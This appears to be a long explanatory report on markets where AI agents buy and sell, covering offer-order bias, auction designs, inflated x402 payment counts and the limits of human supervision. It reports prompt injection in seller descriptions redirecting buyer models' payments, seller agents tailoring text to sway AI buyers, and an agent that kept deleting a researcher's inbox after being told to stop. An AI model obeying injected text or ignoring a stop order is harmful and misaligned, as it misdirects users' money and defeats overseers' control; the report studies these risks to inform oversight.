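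Raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate its ability. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results. The researchers suspect that a longer list leads assistants to write to unsuitable businesses, whose poor proposals then arrive early and get accepted.

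They also let businesses lie in their descriptions. Some invented satisfied customers or claimed awards they had not won, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most direct attack was prompt injection, text in a description that imitates instructions to the buyer's model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly everything. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics, but the strongest injection sometimes worked on it. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to mislead, and injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business.

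### Why answering first beat answering well

The largest distortion was a bias toward the first proposal received, which arose without any dishonesty. In a test with three competing businesses, the assistants accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. *Magentic Marketplace* reports that the first was usually 10 to 30 times as likely to be accepted as the third. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor, accepting the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of about 4.5. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time under some conditions.

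These percentages compare proposals by order of arrival, not quality, so they do not show how much money the customers lost. Taking the first of three equally good offers is sensible. For a one-cent purchase, it may be sensible even when the offers differ, because comparing sellers can cost more than it saves. But an agent that stops at the first acceptable offer will miss any better one that comes later, and the researchers conclude that their agents were not really comparing offers.

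Suppose two translation agents each have costs of $4 per job. One answers within a second and charges $7. The other takes three seconds, has better glossaries and charges $6. If buyers take the first offer 90% of the time, then out of 1,000 jobs the faster agent gets 900 and makes a profit of $2,700, while the slower one gets 100 and makes $200. If the slower agent cut its price to $5, it would still get only 100 jobs, and its profit would fall to $100. If it kept its price at $6 but became the faster of the two, it would make $1,800.

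Its operator will therefore spend money on response time before spending it on lower prices or better translations. The first operator then has the same reason to get faster, and both can end up paying for speed that doesn't benefit the customer. Aldridge describes a similar race on stock exchanges, where trading firms must all invest in speed to avoid losing to faster rivals. A buyer's agent can weaken the incentive to compete on speed by collecting offers until a deadline and comparing them together, much as batch auctions do on exchanges.

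### What newer models changed

Later models have overtaken all of those in the Magentic experiments. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests whether an agent acts in its user's interest when scheduling meetings and buying products. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash completed nearly all the tasks, so Qwen3-14B's trouble finishing a purchase no longer seems typical. But they often settled for much less than they could have obtained for their users.

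First offers also still have a strong influence. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), agents traded in a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both post offers. Opening offers varied widely on the side that moved first, but on the other side they clustered around the first offer, although agents didn't have to follow it. A small GPT model partly reversed this pattern. Models also differed in how wide a gap between buying and selling offers they would tolerate before trading. Some held out for more profit and risked making no deal, while others accepted less profit to be sure of one.

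The order of options on a page is a related problem. Magentic's leading models chose almost evenly among businesses at different positions in the search results, but *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shopping agents strongly favour whatever comes first. The paper mainly aims to put a price on the effect of marketing. If an agent is as likely to pick a $10.50 product with a "bestseller" label as the same product at $10 without one, the label is worth a 5% premium to the seller. The agents did not simply copy human reactions to such cues, and their reactions were partly shared across models. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, measures a model's preferences only if the model first passes a check that it isn't just taking the first option.

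Contacting more traders still doesn't ensure a better deal. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reverses the Magentic arrangement by having one seller's agent face several buyers with different budgets. In one version, GPT-5.1 with a high reasoning setting talked to 3.8 buyers on average but sold to the one who valued the item most only 46.5% of the time. With reasoning switched off, it talked to 1.1 buyers on average and sold to that buyer 69.1% of the time. This simpler approach of following the highest opening offer worked because that offer came from the buyer with the largest budget in 63.7% of cases. An agent that the researchers trained for this kind of bargaining talked to 2.4 buyers, waited to agree until the best buyer had raised its offer, and did better than either.

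Sellers' agents have also learned to influence buyers' agents. *Toolflation* (2026) set up 20 markets for software tools, with Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol as the buyer and one of five models writing the sellers' descriptions. Without being told to, the sellers' agents tailored those descriptions to appeal to AI buyers, which distorted the market. In Magentic, by contrast, the researchers had written the false claims themselves.

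None of these studies repeats the Magentic experiment with newer models, so the advantage of 10 to 30 times has been shown only for 2025 models. But agents still give too much weight to what they see first and often fail to get the best available deal.

Magentic's market was also static, since its agents did not learn from earlier deals. *BazaarBench* (2026) has a more persistent market, in which 100 agents trade second-hand goods for 30 simulated days. The researchers can give 20 of the agents a different model while the others keep theirs, and trace safety failures to the transactions they affect.

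### Who gets a scarce service

The buyers described so far have not had to compete, but many agents may want the same seller at once, as with the top-ranked translator in the previous section. Aldridge calls allocation (the choice of who gets served) the missing layer of the agent protocols.

Suppose a translation agent can take one more job before morning, at a cost of $4, and three buyers' agents value that job at $12, $9 and $7. The combined gain to buyer and seller is largest if the $12 buyer gets it.

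| Method | Possible result | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Posted price of $6 | The $7 buyer asks first and pays $6 | $3 |
| Haggling with one buyer at a time | The seller settles with the $9 buyer at $8 | $5 |
| Sealed auction, winner pays the second-highest bid | The $12 buyer wins and pays $9 | $8 |

A posted price, which x402 uses, is quick and simple, and buyers gain nothing by misstating their values. But when several buyers would pay it, the service goes to whoever arrives first. A higher price would favour those who value the service most, but the seller has to guess how high to set it. If the price is $10 and only the buyers who value the service at $9 and $7 turn up, the seller earns nothing, even though both value it above its cost.

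Haggling lets the price adapt to the buyer. It is also the default when two agents deal directly, according to Aldridge, and bargaining power then decides how they split the gains. In the example, the seller would have to talk to all three buyers to find the $12 one, which GPT-5.1 often failed to do. The outcome may also depend on which buyer has the stronger model, so a buyer with a weaker one could lose the translation to a buyer that needs it less.

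An auction makes the buyers compete directly. When the winner pays the second-highest bid, each buyer does best by bidding exactly what the job is worth to it. Suppose the job is worth $12 to one buyer and the highest rival bid is $9. Bidding $10 instead of $12 would gain the buyer nothing, since it would still pay $9, and it would lose if a rival bid $11. Bidding $15 would change the result only if the highest rival bid were between $12 and $15, and then the buyer would pay more than the job is worth to it. An agent therefore needs no bargaining skill, only a good estimate of what the job is worth to its principal. This would remove much of the advantage of a stronger model.

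Auctions also have drawbacks. Bidders must be present at the same time or wait for one another, and an auction for a one-cent database lookup could cost more than the lookup. A single bidder has no competition, so the seller needs a minimum price to avoid selling at a loss, and has to guess at that minimum just as it would guess at a posted price.

A buyer with a choice of sellers can make them compete instead. In bond markets, a customer sends a request for quotes to several dealers at once and takes the best reply. A research agent could do the same with translators, which would also keep it from accepting the first offer. Aldridge cites evidence from credit derivatives that customers typically contact only a few dealers. One reason is that a dealer who wins against many others has cause to fear that it misjudged the price.

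### An exchange for agents' work

In *Agent Exchange*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) propose a permanent auction house for jobs. They model it on online advertising, where programs bid to show an advertisement and the sale takes less than a tenth of a second. A user's request first becomes a structured task with a budget, a deadline and a required quality. The exchange announces the task to groups of agents, called hubs, and each hub bids with a plan for the whole job. The exchange scores the bids on price, quality, time and risk, and selects a winner. A second stage assigns parts of the job to agents within the winning hub, and a formula divides the reward according to each agent's contribution.

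The payment rule adapts the second-price auction to these combined scores to encourage honest bids. If too few hubs are available for real competition, the exchange assigns the job directly at a standard price based on past deals. Without this fallback, the few remaining bidders would have a lot of power.

The evidence for the design is weak. Yang and colleagues simulated 1,350 allocations with ten agents whose profiles they derived from real software tools. The auction achieved an average quality score of 0.934, against 0.929 for choosing agents at random. Three simpler rules scored slightly higher, at 0.938 or 0.939. Yang and colleagues call the auction's lead over random choice statistically significant, but the variation within each method was more than ten times as large. All ten agents had recorded success rates above 95%, which left little room for any method to improve the results.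 They also assumed that agents report their abilities honestly, so the simulation could not test whether the auction discourages lying.

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) makes a better case for a simpler design, in which agents bid to answer each prompt and the winner pays its own bid. Agents have a reason to bid less than what the job is worth to them, so the job can go to the wrong agent. In simulations based on a large dataset of model performance, the resulting losses were often much smaller than the theoretical worst case. The paper proves tighter limits on the loss when models are close in ability, or when the same tasks are hard for them and the analysis can account for this.

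Both designs are mainly for choosing which seller gets a job. The translation agent with one free slot must instead choose among buyers. A similar auction could handle this, but the exchange would have to collect bids from buyers' agents and track how much capacity each seller has left.

Aldridge proposes a way to allocate products without relying on money. Each agent reports a few weights for the features its principal cares about, such as price or battery life, and a central program matches agents to products. In 100 simulated markets, this reduced the share of agents that did worse than the average result of random assignment from 50.3% to 15.6%. It did about as well as letting the agents choose in turn. But an agent could sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences, and the program's test for whether a fair allocation was feasible succeeded in only 22 of the 100 markets.

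Without such a rule, a scarce service at a posted price goes to whichever agent asks first, so buyers have the same reason as sellers to invest in speed.

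## How much agents really trade with one another

Published figures for the agent economy run to hundreds of thousands of agents and hundreds of millions of payments. They often mix up four quantities that can differ enormously:

- registered agents, which are entries in a directory
- payments made through a protocol such as x402
- payments between independent parties, where buyer and seller have different owners
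- payments that an AI agent decided to make without a person's approval

One developer can register a thousand agents that never do any work, and one script can make a million payments to another wallet with the same owner. A person, rather than an AI agent, can also use x402 to buy something from a stranger. Even a purchase by an AI agent counts as agent-to-agent trade only if the seller is also an AI agent.

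Registrations are the easiest measure of agent activity to count, but the least informative. Working entries are scarce in the ERC-8004 registers, and Xiong and colleagues found that ownership of the entries is concentrated on two of the three blockchains. The top 1% of wallets own 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base, a blockchain network that Coinbase developed.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 registrations on 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026. The total on BNB Smart Chain had risen from 90,145 in May to 238,206, which probably reflects real growth. But their totals for Ethereum and Base are lower than those Xiong and colleagues reported for almost three months earlier. Jin and colleagues used a public index, while Xiong and colleagues read the registrations directly from the blockchains, so their counting methods seem to differ.

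### What an x402 payment leaves on the blockchain

Suppose a program buys a weather forecast through x402. The server replies with 402, a long-unused web code for "payment required", along with a price and a wallet address. The buyer's program signs an authorisation to transfer that amount in USDC, a dollar token. Once the facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, the token's software logs the paying and receiving wallets, the amount, the time and the facilitator's wallet. The request and the forecast travel over the ordinary web, so the blockchain doesn't show what the program bought or whether it arrived. It also doesn't show who owns the paying and receiving wallets, or whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent decided to pay.

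### 136.7 million payments in 280 days

Ling, Zhou and colleagues published the most thorough count so far in July 2026, in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* They examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. In those 280 days, 491,587 wallets made 136,708,672 payments worth $44,121,384. The average payment was about $0.32, and wallets made about 488,000 payments a day, worth about $158,000 in total.

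The dollar total depends heavily on the counting rule, because nothing on the blockchain labels a transfer as x402. Ling and colleagues counted only USDC transfers that used a signed authorisation of the kind described above and were submitted by one of 30 known facilitators. Without the facilitator condition, the total would have been $772 million. Counting every USDC transfer from any wallet that had ever submitted such an authorisation would have given $42.3 billion, nearly a thousand times their figure.

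A single facilitator submitted 63.5% of the payments, which matters for any attempt to halt this trade.

### Does the money leave the cluster?

Researchers looking for fake trading on exchanges usually check for automation, regular timing and identical amounts. Those signs don't help much here, because an honest agent that buys a one-cent data update every few minutes shows all of them. Ling and colleagues instead asked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's group of wallets.

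They first grouped wallets by funding source, much as Xiong and colleagues did with reviewers, but ignored large shared sources such as exchanges. They also grouped wallets whose addresses shared an unusual ending that someone must have chosen.

Suppose an operator gives ten wallets $50 each, and they spend it all on 50,000 one-cent purchases from a service that the same operator funded. If the service sends all the money back to the operator, the payments count as fictitious, as does any payment a wallet makes to itself. If the service sends back $495 and spends $5 elsewhere, the cluster is not completely closed, so the 50,000 payments count as internal. If one of the wallets also buys a forecast from a service outside the cluster, that purchase counts as unattributed. Ling and colleagues do not call unattributed payments genuine, because the buyer and seller could still have a connection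 that the method missed.

| | Share of payments | Share of value | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | 54.08% | $23.9 million | $0.82 |
| Internal | 63.78% | 16.82% | $7.4 million | $0.09 |
| Unattributed | 15.02% | 29.09% | $12.8 million | $0.63 |
| All | 100% | 100% | $44.1 million | $0.32 |

The overall average of $0.32 is not typical of any of the three groups. Fictitious payments raise it and internal ones lower it.

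Nearly all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of one another. The largest internal cluster belongs to an operator called lnpay. Its 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's own service, which took in $415,765 and returned 98.3% of it to the wallet that had funded the cluster.

An internal payment may be legitimate. A company that manages wallets for many customers' agents may fund them all from one account, and on the blockchain this looks much like an operator paying itself. Ling and colleagues make no claim about intent, but they exclude these payments from independent trade, just as one would not count a payment processor's internal bookkeeping as sales. The clustering could also be wrong in places. If they keep only clusters supported by at least two separate signs, the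 combined share of fictitious and internal payments falls from 85% to 72%.

Independent trade over the 280 days totalled between $187,861 and $20.3 million, or about $670 to $72,000 a day. The upper bound includes everything that the test did not prove fictitious, and would be $12.8 million without the internal payments. The lower bound includes only the unattributed money that reached a service in Coinbase's public x402 catalogue.

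Both ends of this range are uncertain. Some of the $187,861 could have come from sellers' own wallets that the method failed to link to them. For the upper end, Ling and colleagues trained models to recognise payers that behave like manufactured traffic, and a majority of the models flagged 88% of the payers in the unattributed group. The people who labelled the training examples may have had a stereotyped idea of fake traffic, and the 88% is a share of payers, not of the amount spent. Even so, the result suggests that the true figure is well below $20 million.

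### Why the count is easy to inflate

Each payment costs the payer almost nothing, because the facilitator pays the network fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each, and a second estimate was less than half that. The operator needs some money to circulate but gets nearly all of it back. All but $6,917 of lnpay's money returned to its funder, and lnpay made more than 4,500 payments for each dollar that did not return.

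A high count also brings rewards. Public rankings order services by the number of completed payments, and promoters of some crypto tokens cite payment volume as a reason to buy. Ling and colleagues conclude that the count measures how easily someone can manufacture payments rather than how many people or agents use x402.

Between October and December 2025, the number of wallets paying through x402 fell from 175,234 to 46,791, while the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 920. If x402 had been winning customers, the number of paying wallets should have grown. On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator began charging for each payment, and the number of payments began its longest steep decline. Some large operators were winding down at around the same time, so the fee may not explain all of the decline. The release of a new version of x402 in December had no visible effect on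 the number of payments.

### Thousands of listings, few sellers

In June 2026 Coinbase's catalogue had 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base, but these shared only 811 distinct recipients. Together, two of the recipients had created 77% of the listings and earned about $2,234.

Of the 811 recipients, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. The median amount received among the 624 was $3.96, which a developer could easily generate by testing the service. Ling and colleagues also sent one request to each of the 910 web hosts in the catalogue, and only 474 replied with a demand for payment. Some of the others may still work, since a host might have been down at that moment or needed a different kind of request.

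The services that advertise most do not take in the most money. The six recipients that had earned more than $100,000 had at most 58 listings each, while others had 100 or more. The biggest earners were mainly the centres of fictitious or internal clusters.

### Who decided to pay

None of these numbers isolates payments that an AI agent chose to make. Any program can use x402, including a ten-line script that buys the same data every hour without using an AI model.

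Payers of advertised services outside the known clusters were much more active at some hours of the day than at others, whereas payers in the fictitious and internal groups paid at a nearly constant rate around the clock. The daily rhythm suggests that people's activity drives the more credible payments. But the rhythm would look the same whether people clicked "buy" each time or asked an assistant a question and it made several purchases without their approval.

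The pattern of payments also doesn't resemble agents hiring one another. If they were, a translation agent, for example, would receive money from a research agent and spend some of it on a glossary service. Ling and colleagues found almost no such chains. Money mostly went from a group of wallets to one central recipient, and among the 40 largest recipients the typical pair had no payers in common. This pattern alone doesn't prove manipulation, because a legitimate data service with many customers would produce a similar one. An agent could also receive money in one wallet and spend from another, which would hide a chain.

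Jin and colleagues sampled registered agents that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to use outside software, and found 605 wallets linked to them. Of these, 445 had sent at least one successful transaction since January, and together they had sent 87,359. About 15% of the transactions were trades on decentralised exchanges, which are programs on a blockchain that swap one token for another. More than half were calls to other programs whose purpose the researchers could not identify. They caution that an agent may not have initiated every transaction, since a wallet's owner can also send them by hand.

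Blockchain studies also miss payments made elsewhere, such as those by company card, prepaid credit or monthly invoice. These could easily exceed payments on x402, since many businesses already buy software and data in these ways. Coverage of blockchains is incomplete too. On Solana, another network, Ling and colleagues found 49.5 million payments worth $9 million, but they had to use a looser rule and did not apply the three-way test. Their study period also ended a week before OKX AI opened.

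### A newer count, from August

Jin and colleagues also counted x402 payments, in the 30 days up to the start of August 2026. Their measurements are the most recent, and at first sight they seem to come from a different market.

| | Ling and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2025 to June 2026 | 30 days to early August 2026 |
| Payments per day | 488,000 | 388,000 |
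| Value per day | $158,000 | $21,300 |
| Average payment | $0.32 | $0.055 |
| Paying wallets | 491,587 | 16,892 |
| Receiving wallets | 116,781 | 84,314 |
| Known facilitators | 30 | 21 |
| Test for independence | Yes | No |

Both studies cover USDC payments on Base and identify them through lists of known facilitators. Much of the difference in value comes from the different periods they cover. Wallets that paid themselves in November 2025 account for about half of the $44.1 million, and they had long since stopped by the later period. Jin and colleagues may also have missed some payments because their list of facilitators was shorter.

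The August figure is much higher than the roughly 145,500 payments a day that Ling and colleagues counted in the first half of 2026. However, a jump of about 395,000 payments a day on 9 June came from one wallet paying one other wallet. If that pair was still active in July, it could account for the whole total. Jin and colleagues report an average of 689 payments per buyer, which would not reveal such a pair.

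They describe the result as an active market with a broad range of sellers, about five for every buyer. Their data contain five receiving wallets for every paying wallet, but one business can have thousands. The whole Coinbase catalogue had only 811 recipients in June, so it is unlikely that 84,314 separate sellers were active a few weeks later. Without a test of whether the wallets are independent, the August count supports only the claim that payments were made.

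### Agents at banks and brokers

Financial firms handle far more money than x402 does, and regulators can ask them directly what their agents are allowed to do. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, presents the fourth AI survey that the Bank has carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which included the questions on agents.

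Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The most common types helped with office work and coding. All the firms with agents used them to support decisions. At 46% of the firms, agents could act within fixed rules, and at 22% they needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy to start and complete actions with little human involvement as they acted.

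The 46% is closer to the idea of a mandate than the 2%, which has received most of the press coverage. An agent that acts within fixed rules may complete a task without anyone approving it, just as the research agent may buy a translation for up to $8. This is still not a market, because of the kinds of task firms give their agents. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

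The sample is small and the firms described themselves, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry, but they are consistent with reports about individual firms. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the *Financial Times*.

A survey by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance appears to contradict this. CIO Dive reports that the survey found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those, or about 58% of all the firms, gave them autonomy. The two results are compatible if the alliance's figure includes agents that act within fixed rules, which the British regulators counted separately from agents with broad autonomy.

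Private investors have taken up agentic trading faster than large institutions. By September 2026, the American broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*). By comparison, its paid membership programme has 5 million subscribers. On its third-quarter results call in October, the company listed agentic trading among 17 new products (金融界, 2026, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*).

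The figure of 150,000 accounts is closer to a count of registered agents than to a measure of how much they trade. Some of the accounts may hold only a few dollars or never have placed an order, and the figure doesn't show how often the owners step in. When one of these agents buys a share, the seller may be a person, a pension fund or a market maker's conventional program. No published figure shows how often the other party is also an AI agent.

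## Why human supervision falls behind

Owners of Robinhood's agentic accounts and banks that deploy agents remain responsible for what their agents do. Whether they can stop a fault in time depends on the supervision lag, which is the time from the start of the fault until a person has noticed it, decided what to do and acted.

Agents interact at machine speed when their dealings are so fast or so numerous that serious harm can build up within the supervision lag. There is no fixed threshold in milliseconds, because it depends partly on how long that lag is. If a faulty agent makes one worthless $5 purchase a minute and its owner stops it after ten minutes, the loss is $50. If the fault starts at 6 pm on Friday and nobody looks until 10 am on Monday, the agent keeps buying at the same rate and the loss reaches $19,200.

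An automatic alarm shortens only the time it takes to notice a problem. Someone still has to work out whether a jump in purchases is a fault or just a busy day, and if it is a fault, find the right way to stop it. Even at Knight Capital, a specialist trading firm, a faulty program traded for about 45 minutes in 2012 before staff stopped it.

### Slow agents can still outrun people

Exchange algorithms outpace people because they take each action so quickly. Wang and Saxena put the typical delay in high-frequency trading at less than 0.0001 seconds. Agents built on language models are much slower. According to *Agentic Trading* (2026), even lightweight language models need hundreds of milliseconds, and step-by-step reasoning takes seconds, so trading systems leave the quickest reactions to fixed rules or small neural networks. TradingAgents, the most widely used of the 15 academic systems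 Wang and Saxena examined, takes more than four minutes to reach a decision.

A person could keep up with one decision every four minutes, but not with thousands of agents working in parallel. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, a service on which 3,505 agents traded cryptocurrency with their users' money for 21 days. Together they called their language model 7.5 million times, which is about once every 14 minutes per agent and more than four times a second across all agents. Many calls may not have led to a trade, but a person checking all of them would have had about a quarter of a second for each.

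Agents can also trigger one another in chains. Suppose a fault makes every agent that receives an order place two more with other agents, and each agent takes a minute to do so. One order leads to 2 new ones after a minute, 4 after two minutes and 1,024 after ten, even though no agent is fast and each principal sees only two purchases. The chain would die out if each order led to fewer than one new order on average. Long chains seem rare at present, since Ling and colleagues found almost none among x402 payments.

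### What a fault costs before anyone stops it

If a fault continues at a steady rate, its cost is simple to estimate:

loss before intervention = deals per second × average loss per deal × supervision lag in seconds.

A fleet that makes 40 faulty deals a second and loses $0.50 on each loses $20 a second. With a supervision lag of ten minutes, it loses $12,000. The fleet would need only 400 agents, each making one deal every ten seconds, though 40 deals a second is about seven times the average rate of all the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues counted on Base.

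Now let the rate double every minute, as in the chain above:

1. At the start, the fleet loses $20 a second, or $1,200 a minute.
2. After *t* minutes, it is losing money at a rate of $1,200 × 2^*t* a minute.
3. Adding up the losses over ten minutes (the integral of that rate) gives $1,200 × (2^10 − 1) ÷ ln 2.
4. Since 2^10 − 1 is 1,023 and ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693, the total is about $1.77 million.

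This assumes that the rate rises smoothly. If it jumped only at the end of each minute, the loss would be about $1.23 million.

| Faulty deals per second at the start | Growth | Loss after 5 minutes | Loss after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| 40 | Doubles every minute | $53,700 | $1.77 million |
| 1 | Doubles every minute | $1,340 | $44,300 |

Growth matters more than starting speed. A fleet that starts at one deal a second and doubles its speed every minute loses $1.77 million in ten minutes, more than three times as much as a fleet that makes 40 deals a second throughout. Half of that $1.77 million is lost in the last minute, so stopping the fleet a minute sooner saves as much as halving its starting speed.

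Under the formula, the fleet would be making almost 41,000 deals a second by the tenth minute, but a real fleet would probably run out of money or sellers before then. If the fleet consisted of 1,000 agents with $50 each, and every faulty deal was a worthless 50-cent purchase, the loss would stop at $50,000 after just under five minutes. The formula also treats the loss per deal as constant, but in a falling market each sale can push the price down further and make the next one more costly.

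### Approving each deal

A person who approves each deal can catch a wrong product, an odd seller or an excessive price before any money moves, but approval takes time. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who had to approve all 18 actions of a simulated assistant spent about eight seconds on each. At that pace, approving the 5,000 one-cent purchases in the earlier example would take 11 hours, and a fleet making 40 deals a second would need more than 300 people working without a break. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has called it unrealistic to rely on a person for every agent action, as Seers (2026) reported for Reuters.

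Long before that point, people begin to click "allow" out of habit. The best evidence comes from coding agents, which often ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone is weak evidence. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request partway through the session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

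An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used the results to justify making this check the default, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own projects. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of failures and found that users' review of the agent's actions played a part in 105. In 80, the user had approved everything in advance, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to get on with the work, so developers should not take it as a sign that the user trusts the agent to make the same decision alone.

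Even a careful reviewer can miss harm that only becomes visible across several deals. An order for one translation looks reasonable even if the agent has already bought the same translation 99 times. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem with an approval screen that links each request to earlier actions and shows their combined consequences.

### Watching and intervening

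Someone who watches totals instead of single deals would notice the hundred identical translations. Experienced users of coding agents seem to move towards this kind of supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic suggests that experienced users still pay attention but step in only when something goes wrong.

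This works for coding partly because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and most mistakes are reversible. The faulty fleet would make 1,800 deals in 45 seconds. Stopping the fleet would prevent further purchases but not recover x402 payments that had already settled.

The person supervising an agent also needs a control that works. Yan cites the case of a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and continued when told to stop. Blocking an agent's wallet is safer than sending it another message because the block doesn't depend on the agent obeying.

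### Setting a mandate in advance

Software can enforce a mandate without waiting for a human supervisor. The payment software that blocks payments above $8 for a translation can also block the thousandth purchase in an hour. Tomašev and colleagues argue that guardrails must be in place beforehand because real-time human oversight will often be impossible.

Rules of this kind can enforce any limit the principal can state in advance, such as a price, a total, a rate of spending or a list of sellers. They do not stop an agent from paying $6 for a useless translation. One principal's mandate also cannot prevent the combined effect of thousands of agents that all stay within their own limits.

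People may also be reluctant to let a rule decide. Yan divided 113 people from outside the software industry into three groups, who supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of errands and travel. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the person had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on those that an AI reviewer referred to them. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including spending money and deleting things.

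| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group with rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because 114 of its 140 rules were "ask" rules. These sent most decisions back to the participants, who approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, only 15 were approved automatically by an "allow" rule. The "never" rules stopped all 31 actions they covered.

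The comparison has weaknesses. Yan added some people to the third group later, without random assignment, and participants may have been happy with some of the extras. All 31 people in that group who received a request to phone the airport and confirm the flight approved it. The rules also covered whole categories, so the experiment provides little evidence about a fixed budget or price ceiling. But it does suggest that a mandate full of "ask" rules amounts to approving each deal individually.

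Category rules need something to decide what belongs in each category. When Yan tested an AI classifier for this, it let through 14% of the software tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. A price ceiling avoids this problem because the payment software only compares two numbers.

A sensible arrangement would therefore use software to limit how much agents spend and how fast, have a person watch the totals, and require individual approval only for a few large or unusual purchases. People are more likely to read approval requests when they get only a few a day.

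### Price spikes that end before a person can react

The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues argued in 2013 that people could no longer supervise stock markets at the shortest timescales. Their study, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, analysed 18,520 sudden rises and falls in American share prices between 2006 and 2011. In each, the price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. On 7 October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered.

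Johnson and colleagues described a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. In *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), a University of Miami press release, Johnson explained that very fast algorithms have few strategies to choose from, so many of them do the same thing at once and form what he called a "cyber mob".

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) dispute this explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, a response to an earlier version of the study. They analyzed 5,140 events from four volatile months and attributed 68% to intermarket sweep orders, which a trader can execute on one exchange without waiting for a search for better prices elsewhere. American rules protected only the best price on each exchange, so a large sweep order could run through all the offers on one exchange while better offers further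 down the order books of other exchanges went unused.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found 5,529 mini flash crashes in 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, a single order moved the best available price by at least 0.5%. A person can send such an order, so these crashes can happen without algorithms reacting to one another. However, the data recorded times only to the nearest second, which is coarse for events this short.

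*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) used more precise data on 100 heavily traded stocks in each of two later years. It counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although 444 of the 2021 events happened in American Airlines shares on a single day. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event began, so the paper attributes the events to brief shortages of liquidity, which can occur whether people or programs cancel their offers. *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events* (Desagre, Laly and Petitjean, 2025) found no evidence that high-frequency traders start extreme price shocks, but did find that these traders make the shocks worse.

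The "cyber mob" is therefore a doubtful explanation for most of these events, but they are still a problem for supervisors. The events that Golub and colleagues studied lasted 0.41 seconds on average, too short for anyone to intervene, regardless of who sent the first order. Braun and colleagues found that prices recovered completely within the next 100 trades in fewer than 40% of the events they followed.

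### Shrinking decision times at financial firms

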